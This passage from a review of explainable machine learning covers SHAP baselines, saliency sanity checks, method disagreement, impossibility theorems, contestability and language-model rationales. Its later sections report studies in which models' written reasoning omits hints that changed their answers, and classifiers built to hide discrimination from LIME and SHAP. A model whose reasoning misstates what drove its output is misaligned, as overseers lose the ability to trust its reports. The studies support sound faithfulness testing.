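The classifier and the payment are the same in every row. In the last row, the attributions are the averages of the two above, and the merchant has replaced the device as the main reason. An analyst could see the main reason change from one day to the next if the bank refreshed its comparison payments overnight. It can also change by chance, because SHAP runs that draw different comparison cases can explain the same decision differently (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that explanations also depend on how features are encoded.

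Sarpong and Commey reply that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline, or present the result as the only correct one. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg take a similar view in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024). They treat an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, and ask researchers to state which human question each statistic answers.

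This reply is partly convincing. The 0 for the new device is correct if the question is why this payment scored higher than a domestic payment from a new device. But an analyst who sees a 0 beside "new device" could easily conclude that the device made no difference to the flag, when the same payment from a known device would have scored 0.20 and passed. This risk is greater when the baseline resembles the case, because every feature they share gets a 0. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) recommends choosing similar cases as the baseline, to make the comparison more relevant.

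### Heatmaps that survive a broken classifier

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones.

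Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, and found them very similar.

When much of the network was randomised, the Integrated Gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original ones. A viewer would miss this change if the heatmap coloured pixels only by the size of their attribution, without separate colours for positive and negative evidence.

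A heatmap that fails this check might still trace the ribs and the edge of a lesion crisply on a radiologist's screen. It would look like good evidence, but it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. The radiologist can't tell this from a single scan, so somebody has to run the check beforehand.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the images used. When a photograph contains one object, a heatmap that follows the object may be right and still look much like one from a random network. The paper therefore used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network.

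*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that SplitLRP's heatmaps stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients did fairly well on a weather model's forecasts of Hurricane Laura, despite its poor reputation on these tests. A test result therefore applies only to a method used with a particular model and kind of data.

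Some applied researchers now check their own explanations this way. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, reports that its attributions became significantly weaker when the network's weights were randomised. A change in where the highlights fall would be more convincing, since random weights may just produce smaller numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test, comparing an explanation's score on some measure of quality with the scores from many randomised networks. With 20 such networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Passing such a test still proves little, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and yet describe them badly.

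### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

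Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave some defendants rankings that ran in opposite directions. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which worked with patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, worked with single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

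In a second study, researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Most reviewers see the output of only one method, usually as a bar chart, with no sign that another method would have ranked the reasons differently.

Part of the disagreement is less troubling because the methods measure different things. In the data on defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how a tiny change in a feature affects the score, and the second estimates how much each feature contributes to it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method treats features it leaves out and how it handles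 joint effects, such as the card payment's extra 0.40. It then looks for groups of cases on which the explanations agree.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning sign but cautions that methods can agree and still be wrong. For the card payment, LIME, occlusion and the original Shapley calculation all rank the new device first and the foreign merchant second, but none of them shows that either feature alone would have been harmless.

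Explanations can also differ because the classifiers do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models had different sets of three most important features, and in 8.0% the sets did not overlap. Each explanation may be perfectly faithful to its own model. An analyst would notice this only after the classifier was updated, when it still flagged a familiar kind of payment but for different reasons.

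In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that some of this instability is unavoidable, and checked the proof by computer. Suppose a bank records both "new device" and "new browser", which nearly always occur together. One training run may produce a classifier that relies mostly on the device, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on the browser. Unless it declares a tie, a ranking of the two by importance must either change between the classifiers or misdescribe one of them.

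Feature-importance rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets tested. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which brought ranking reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features roughly tied. The proof and the remedy concern a feature's importance over all cases, so they don't directly apply to one flagged payment. The average also no longer describes the specific classifier that flagged the payment.

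### Manipulated explanations

The failures described so far can happen without bad intent, but a dishonest supplier could also design a classifier to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, communities and loans to build classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender. Under LIME and SHAP, most of these decisions appeared to rest on harmless features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

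A weakness of both methods is that they depend on altered copies of cases. Many of these copies look nothing like real cases, so a classifier may behave differently on them. If it used gender only on real cases, a loan officer reviewing an application would still see an ordinary-looking list of reasons, perhaps headed by the size of the repayments, with gender low down or missing.

This attack requires someone to build a deceptive classifier on purpose. The ones that Slack and colleagues built discriminated on real cases, so a simple audit comparing decisions for men and women, or for different races, would have exposed them without any explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a technical defence. The underlying weakness also affects classifiers that were not built to deceive. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the default version of Kernel SHAP can fill in missing values unrealistically.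 The classifier's more or less arbitrary scores for impossible customers then affect the attributions for real ones.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Suppose a classifier scores payments by their amount alone. A £500 payment scores 0.80, and the average score across all payments is 0.10. The Shapley value for the amount is then 0.70, the entire difference, because the classifier uses no other input. The value would be the same whether the score rises or falls as the amount increases around £500. It might fall if fraudsters tend to stay just under some limit. An analyst who takes the 0.70 bar to mean "a larger payment would have looked worse" may therefore be wrong about the direction.

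Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. It covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

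The theorem also assumes that features can take many values, that the baseline includes cases some distance from the one under review, and that the classifier comes from a flexible family such as neural networks. Now take any two ways the score might behave near the case, such as rising or falling with the amount. Someone tries to tell from the attribution which of them is true. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out when the first is present. Then, in the worst case over the family,

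specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit. The proof keeps the classifier unchanged near the case and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has any chosen value.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature's value would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. However, these tests changed one pixel at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at regions.

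Some later papers describe the theorem incorrectly. Caraker and colleagues present it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that methods must disagree. The theorem instead limits what a person can conclude from Shapley values about nearby cases.

Attributions reveal how a linear model behaves, and a gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Running the classifier on altered cases always works if there are enough of them. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with 10 features and a limit on how fast the score can change, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. A reviewer's question usually takes far fewer runs to answer. For example, checking whether the flag would disappear if the device were known takes a single run.

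An explanation can also credit groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed. For the card payment, a grouped attribution could give 0.20 to the device, 0.10 to the merchant and a separate 0.40 to their combination. An analyst could then recover every score in the table from these three numbers.

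Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) extend the argument to anchors and counterfactuals in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the ways the classifier could behave on other cases than the decision alone does. Many explanations of complex classifiers don't meet even this low standard.

| Explanation | Informative about a classifier of any complexity? | What would make it informative |
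|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | A limit on how abruptly the slope changes |
| SHAP | No | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | Only with 100% precision | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Only if it is the nearest possible one | A decision tree of limited depth |

Suppose an analyst is correctly told that a £500 payment would have passed at £480. A sufficiently irregular classifier could still flag the same payment at £479 and £481. The software could rule out such irregularity between £480 and £500 if it guaranteed that no nearer counterfactual existed, but practical search methods don't guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the results hold for any finite number of them.

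Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and leave merely probable conclusions to future work. They accept that explanations are useful hints for people debugging a model or exploring data. For decisions with serious consequences, they want the explanation to come with information about how complex or stable the classifier is. For example, the analyst's screen might state that the decision stays the same for all amounts between £470 and £530, if the bank has established this.

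### Testing an explanation method

Most tests of faithfulness change some features, run the classifier again and compare the result with what the attributions would predict. A common measure, infidelity, is the average of

(predicted fall in score − actual fall in score)²

over a chosen set of changes. The card payment shows how much depends on that choice. The actual falls are 0.60 for the device, 0.50 for the merchant and 0.70 for both together.

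| Method | Attributions (A, B) | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, removing one or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60, 0.50 | 0 | 0.053 |
| LIME | 0.47, 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Shapley values | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

Occlusion scores perfectly if the test removes only one feature at a time, but does worst of the three methods if the test also removes both features together, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either result.

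Other tests have different weaknesses, several of which Sarpong and Commey list. Deleting the top-ranked features can lower the score merely because the altered case is unlike the data the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier without those features avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation and may not distinguish between the explanation methods, as in Katakam's tests on real data. Comparing a heatmap with a doctor's own markings measures whether the heatmap looks plausible to a doctor. If a classifier relied on a hospital's watermark, an accurate heatmap would highlight the watermark, which no doctor would mark. Planting a known cue in the training data provides a correct answer to check explanations against, but only for cues of that kind.

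A bank can avoid some of these problems by testing the conclusion its analysts draw. If they assume that correcting the top-ranked feature would remove the flag, the bank can change that feature in a few hundred flagged payments, run the classifier again and count how many flags disappear. The example payment passes this test at a threshold of 0.5, whichever feature is ranked first. It would fail if the threshold were 0.25 and the baseline were a domestic payment from a new device, because the foreign merchant would be ranked first and changing it would leave a score of 0.30, which is still high enough to be flagged.

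## Can an explanation show that a decision is wrong?

Many people hope that a reviewer who sees a classifier's reasons will spot an odd one and so catch a mistake. Selbst and Barocas (2018) pointed out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that readers can use an account of what a model does to judge whether the model is right only by relying on their intuition, and that this reliance usually goes unmentioned. They find this unsatisfying because people often value machine learning for finding statistical patterns that defy intuition.

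Even simple models that work often rely on features that seem odd to people. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examined a classifier that used single words to predict whether a text was positive, and found that many of its predictive words seemed unintuitive to people. Participants who saw training examples containing the word in question took longer over each question but made no more correct judgements.

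Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue formally that people can learn what a model will decide from an explanation derived from it, but that they need some knowledge of the task to learn the right answer or where the model errs. In their experiments, participants who could not use such knowledge agreed with the classifier more often, as did those whose intuitions matched the explanation.

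The best case for the hope is therefore a faithful explanation and a reviewer whose intuitions are sound.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out how much that best case can establish. They distinguish three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision matches the facts. The bank flags the payment if it is fraudulent and passes it if not.
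- The epistemically correct decision applies the threshold to the true probability of fraud, given the payment's true features.
- The actual decision applies the threshold to the classifier's estimate of that probability, given the features on record.

If the card payment's fraud score of 0.80 is calibrated, one in five payments with that score are legitimate. Flagging every payment with that score is epistemically correct, but the flag is normatively wrong for the legitimate ones.

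Freiesleben and colleagues then define four levels of contestability, meaning how strong a ground someone has for challenging a decision.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the facts | Relevant facts the classifier never saw |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what the true features warrant | A wrong feature value, or disagreement among equally good models |
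| Somewhere contestability | The decision on some similar case isn't what its features warrant | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is off for some similar case | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels are grounds for reversing the decision under review, because the bottom two concern similar cases and most classifiers get some cases wrong.

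### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues use a toy classifier to show that a decision can be right even when its explanation conflicts with a sound intuition. The classifier has one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. For the bank, *x* could be the size of a payment as a share of the card's limit. The true probability of fraud equals *x*, so the bank should flag payments with *x* above 0.5. The classifier's score is 2*x* up to 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* above it, so the score wrongly falls as payments grow beyond half the limit.

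| x (true probability) | Score | Actual decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.48 | pass | pass |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | flag | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | flag | flag |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | flag | flag |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | pass | flag |

Continuity is the intuition that very similar cases should get the same decision. A counterfactual conflicts with it when a tiny change reverses the decision. If the intuition holds for that pair of cases, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The payments at 0.26 and 0.74 both score 0.52, and a change of 0.02 would remove either flag, but only the flag at 0.26 is wrong. An analyst might well guess the opposite, because "a smaller payment would have passed" sounds sensible and "a larger payment would have passed" sounds absurd.

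Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar absurdity in a decision tree trained on German loan data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. They had picked the rejected applicant who needed the smallest change to be accepted, and the tree was only 68% accurate on data where labelling every applicant a good risk would have been 70% accurate. The example shows that the tree was erratic, but not that this applicant would have repaid the loan.

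Monotonicity is the intuition that a feature pushes the probability in one direction, for example that larger payments are riskier. At *x* = 0.60, LIME would fit the classifier perfectly and report that larger payments lower the score. This contradicts the intuition, which is sound, yet every decision between *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.7 is correct. Only the probability estimates are wrong, such as the score of 0.90 at *x* = 0.55. LIME can show even this only if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the feature's own term in the linear model. Otherwise, the wrong direction could just reflect a poor fit.

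The argument about reasons concerns facts that a reviewer considers sufficient for a decision. Suppose an analyst correctly holds that any payment below half the limit should pass, and an anchor shows that the classifier flags every payment between 0.25 and 0.75 of the limit. The two rules conflict between 0.25 and 0.5, so the classifier must be wrong in that range. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample is a payment at 0.55, which the classifier flags correctly.

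This argument is less convincing than the other two, because the analyst's rule doesn't cover a payment at 0.55. If a rule without exceptions did cover the payment, the flag would be wrong, but the analyst could see that from the rule and the flag, without any anchor. Most real rules also have exceptions. For instance, a very high salary may not justify a loan to someone with large debts.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point for challenging a decision, although they call the signal very weak. A reviewer can reasonably treat an odd reason as a prompt to look further.

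### Evidence that can justify a reversal

The simplest evidence against a decision is an incorrect feature value. Suppose the bank recorded the device as new only because the cardholder had cleared their cookies. With the correct value, the score drops from 0.80 to 0.20 and the payment passes. This argument assumes that the classifier is right about payments when their features are correct, and a bank that relies on the classifier can hardly deny that. The payment could still be fraudulent, but the bank no longer has a reason, by its own standard, to flag it.

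The attribution would look normal in this case. It would assign 0.40 to the new device, which is faithful to the value the classifier received.

Reviewers sometimes catch a classifier's errors without being given an explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. Workers referred 66% of all labelled cases for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they referred almost 60% of those that should have scored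 higher and about 30% of the rest.

The workers could still consult the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the feature values might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the records. Their study looked back at past cases, so it can't show which would have happened.

Disagreement among equally good models is weaker evidence. Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can change its decision on a case, as well as its reasons, without making it less accurate. Suppose the bank trains 20 models by the same process, and 14 flag the payment while 6 pass it. Only one decision is epistemically correct, so either 6 or 14 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about the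 payment:

P(wrong) ≥ min(share of models that flag, share that pass)

The estimate here is 30%. The bound applies to a randomly drawn classifier, not to the particular one the bank uses, and a 14–6 split may still favour the flag. Unanimity also proves little, since all 20 models could make the same mistake. As *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains, disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, not that it is wrong.

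Models disagree to varying degrees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. It also proposes examining where models disagree relative to the threshold, which could support a policy of resolving doubtful cases in the person's favour. Developers can also remove disagreement. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested a procedure that adjusts pairs of models until their predictions are almost identical. Agreement between models adjusted this way is no longer independent evidence that a flag is correct.

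Overruling evidence is information outside the classifier's features that would change the decision. Suppose the cardholder has told the bank about a trip abroad, and the bank has confirmed it. The classifier doesn't use travel notices. Among 1,000 payments with both features, the numbers might be:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed travel notice | 15 | 135 | 10% |
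| No notice | 785 | 65 | 92% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Flagging all 1,000 cases produces 200 errors. Lifting the 150 flags with a travel notice leaves 80 errors, 65 wrong flags and 15 missed frauds. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal probabilities, using additional evidence never increases the expected number of errors. This holds at a threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of error count equally.

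An analyst rarely has such a table and must judge how much a notice lowers the chance of fraud. A notice that a thief could have filed online should count for less than one the bank confirmed by phone.

### Does the argument apply to reviewers?

Freiesleben and colleagues write about people who contest decisions about themselves, such as rejected loan applicants. Extending their analysis to reviewers is an inference, but their negative result should apply to them too, because it already assumes that the reader's intuitions are correct. A reviewer's greater expertise can make that assumption more likely to be true without strengthening the conclusion.

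Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the features and the classifier's output gives any ideally rational decision-maker no new information if they already have both. It can still help real people, who may overlook information they already have. In an example with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated that LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar-case explanations each carried much less useful information on their own than the patient's data did.

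The positive part of the argument may be stronger for reviewers, who can often open records that an affected person never sees. But a reviewer may have to call and ask about things that are obvious to the affected person, such as whether they are abroad.

The standard of proof also differs. A cardholder has to persuade the bank, whereas the analyst only has to decide which outcome is better supported. Several weak signals could justify lifting a flag even if none of them would be enough for a formal challenge.

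Disagreement between models may affect reviewers less when they have plenty of other evidence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored applicants on a ten-point scale and disagreed on 73% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An effect of about one percentage point is still within the margin of error, and would matter when only 5.4% of applicants are admitted. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score triggered a decision automatically. A score might have more influence on an analyst who sees little besides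 the classifier's flag.

### A more favourable view of counterfactuals

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They require only the first for contestability, so it is enough for a counterfactual to show a serious possibility of error. They leave aside cases where a person makes the final decision, so their argument too has to be extended to reviewers.

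Their clearest example is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, they have grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. The objection about nearby errors doesn't apply, because the counterfactual shows what this decision depended on. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds out of their analysis.

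However, finding the right counterfactual can take many checks. Changing both race and sex might change the decision even if changing either one alone would not. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote also describe a classifier that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so a link between veganism and fatigue is plausible. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so Huang and Grote argue that the link doesn't apply to him.

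In this example, a doctor can use the counterfactual to see which part of a long medical history to check, and the diagnosis is the evidence against the classifier's reasoning. Huang and Grote worry that patients lack the medical knowledge to make this connection, but a reviewing doctor would have it. The prediction could still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

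Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong inputs. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual reveals the error only if it includes that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend checking the record with the applicant instead. For other errors, they would let people test several counterfactuals they choose, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of queries, because outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. A bank would have less reason to limit its own analysts' queries.

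### What a review screen should show

Reasons can help an analyst decide what to check first. If the new device has the largest attribution, its record is a sensible place to start. The analyst then needs information that could confirm or undermine the flag. The following list is an untested proposal drawn from the arguments above.

| On the screen | For the card payment | What it helps the analyst find |
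|---|---|---|
| Each feature's value, source and date, with a link to the original record | "New device: yes", with the login record | A wrong input |
| A way to change a value and rescore the case | Known device: 0.20, pass | Whether the wrong input matters |
| Decisions of equally good models, and their scores | 14 of 20 flag | Dependence on arbitrary training choices |
| Relevant information the classifier didn't use | Travel notices and call notes | Overruling evidence |
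| Similar past cases with both decisions, and their outcomes | Confirmed frauds and legitimate payments | Which nearby decisions were wrong |

Freiesleben and colleagues note that real cases could replace counterfactuals in the continuity argument, but that showing them to affected people raises privacy concerns. Bank analysts may already have access to such cases. If two similar payments got different decisions and investigators have established which was fraudulent, an analyst may be able to tell which decision was wrong.

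## What do explanations written by language models add?

A fraud analyst who has no time to interpret bar charts and coefficients might prefer a sentence such as "Flagged because the payment came from a new device and went to a merchant abroad, a common pattern when thieves take over an account." Language models can write such an explanation for any case.

The sentence's last clause is a general claim about fraud that comes from the language model's training text and was not in any attribution for the card payment. Guo and colleagues proved that explanations computed from the features and the classifier's output give an ideally rational reader nothing new. Their proof may not apply to a rationale that draws on outside knowledge. But the claim about fraud might also be false, or true but unrelated to how the classifier scored this payment.

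### When the rationale is written

If the language model is the classifier, it can write its reasoning before the label. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the label. However, the reasoning may not have influenced the label, and it may omit other factors that did.

If the model writes the label before the rationale, the rationale cannot have produced the label. It is a post-hoc explanation in prose, although it may still be a good argument.

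A bank can also keep its existing classifier and have a language model write up the output. Suppose the language model receives the card payment's Shapley values, 0.40 for the new device and 0.30 for the foreign merchant. "The new device contributed most" is a fair summary if the analyst knows the baseline. But the language model might also write that the score would have been 0.40 without the new device, when it would have been 0.20. The write-up has all the limits of the attribution it describes and can add mistakes, but the bank can check it by comparing each statement with the numbers supplied or by running the classifier again.

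### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional moderation classifier is not given a platform's written rules. It infers them from thousands of posts that people have labelled, so changing a rule means retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models that take a policy and a post and return a label with reasoning, so a platform can change a rule by editing its policy. The models are free to download and modify. In March 2026 OpenAI also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

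The sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) numbers each rule. Rule SP2.a covers cold promotion, such as an advert for an online course sent to strangers, and SP0.d allows a single promotion that fits the context, such as a welcome guide for a new subscriber. The platform can ask the model to return the label with the numbers of the rules it applied, a confidence level and a one- or two-sentence rationale.

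Suppose the model flags a message advertising a course and cites SP2.a. The policy defines unsolicited promotion as promotion without a request or an existing relationship, so the moderator knows to check for either one. If the recipient had signed up for news about courses, the flag is wrong under the policy, whatever led the model to raise it. An argument from the policy has an advantage over an attribution here. The policy defines the correct label, so the argument bears directly on whether the flag is right. Fraud is different, because whether a payment is fraudulent depends on who made it and not on a bank's rules.

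The model writes its reasoning in a separate hidden channel before it gives the output, and the guide advises platforms to have the model decide first and "then justify briefly". A moderator whose screen shows only the output therefore reads a justification written after the label. The moderator sees the longer reasoning that came before the label only if someone chooses to display it.

OpenAI first used the approach behind these models to train a language model, rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts. A model can earn that reward by giving a matching label, even if its reasoning leaves out what led to the label.

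OpenAI tested whether models could label content correctly under several policies at once, and both versions did better than gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. OpenAI also reports that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reading a policy takes more time and computing. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model reads. Posts that the small classifiers miss never get a rationale, so a moderator can't use rationales to find them.

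### Testing written reasoning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) introduced the best-known test of language models' written reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint that should not have mattered, such as a user's guess at the answer or a series of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points as the models switched to the answers the hints suggested. Their written reasoning supported these wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the hint.

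A platform could run the same test on its moderation model by adding the note "a senior moderator has already marked this as spam" to 1,000 posts and comparing the labels with and without it. If 100 labels change to spam and the note appears in the reasoning for 30 of them, the reasoning for the other 70 omits a known influence.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to repeat.

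Other tests alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the model gives the same label after one sentence of reasoning as after ten, the last nine probably did not determine the label. Results varied widely between tasks, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

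Each test has limits. If the label stays the same when the rationale is truncated, it may simply have been obvious. A changed label shows that the rationale had some influence, but not that it was complete. Truncation also can't test a rationale written after the label, which is already fixed by then. Planted hints can test rationales written before or after the label, but only for the hints that someone thought to plant. A moderator therefore can't infer that an author's dialect played no part in a flag just because the rationale doesn't mention it.

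### Puzzles and law-school questions

An unfaithful rationale could still help a reviewer if it contained a good argument or a useful fact. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on whether reading a rationale improves decisions.

In the staged puzzle experiment described earlier, the classifier's answer made the 27 students more accurate, while the explanation raised only their confidence. Each student did one block of puzzles with answers and rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other with answers from DCNet, a specialised image network, accompanied by occlusion heatmaps.

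The explanations did not help more when the classifier was wrong than when it was right. Students' accuracy when it was wrong was 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' own confidence mattered more. When their first answer differed from the classifier's, those with the lowest confidence adopted the classifier's answer 82% of the time, and those with the highest did so 36% of the time.

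The other two experiments gave different kinds of help to separate groups of 20 students. Each student answered ten hard questions, and the researchers chose the questions so that the classifier was right on six. The joint accuracies in the table are calculated from the other two columns with *p* = 0.6, and they agree with those Cohen and colleagues report.

| Task | Shown with the classifier's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Joint accuracy |
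|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students corrected 30 of 80 errors with probabilities, more than double the 13 of 80 they corrected with rationales. But across all the groups that had help from a classifier, the differences in the rate of corrected errors narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Accuracy in those groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences, compared with 24.6% for students working alone. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper first appeared as "The Persuasion Paradox",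 and its authors softened the title and the claim in August 2026.

The two puzzle groups also faced different errors. The rationale group saw Claude's answers, and the probability group saw DCNet's answers to a separately chosen set of puzzles. Each group's recovery rate depends on only four wrong answers, and the rationale group's four may have been more tempting.

The LSAT comparison is cleaner, because all 80 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers to the same ten questions. Rationales raised both the agreement rate and the recovery rate, which greater trust alone could not have done. The students who saw rationales were the only group to beat the classifier's own 60% accuracy. They still failed to correct more than half of the errors, and again there were only four wrong answers to correct. No group worked without the classifier, so we can't tell how many of those corrections students would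 have made unaided.

### Why the tasks might differ

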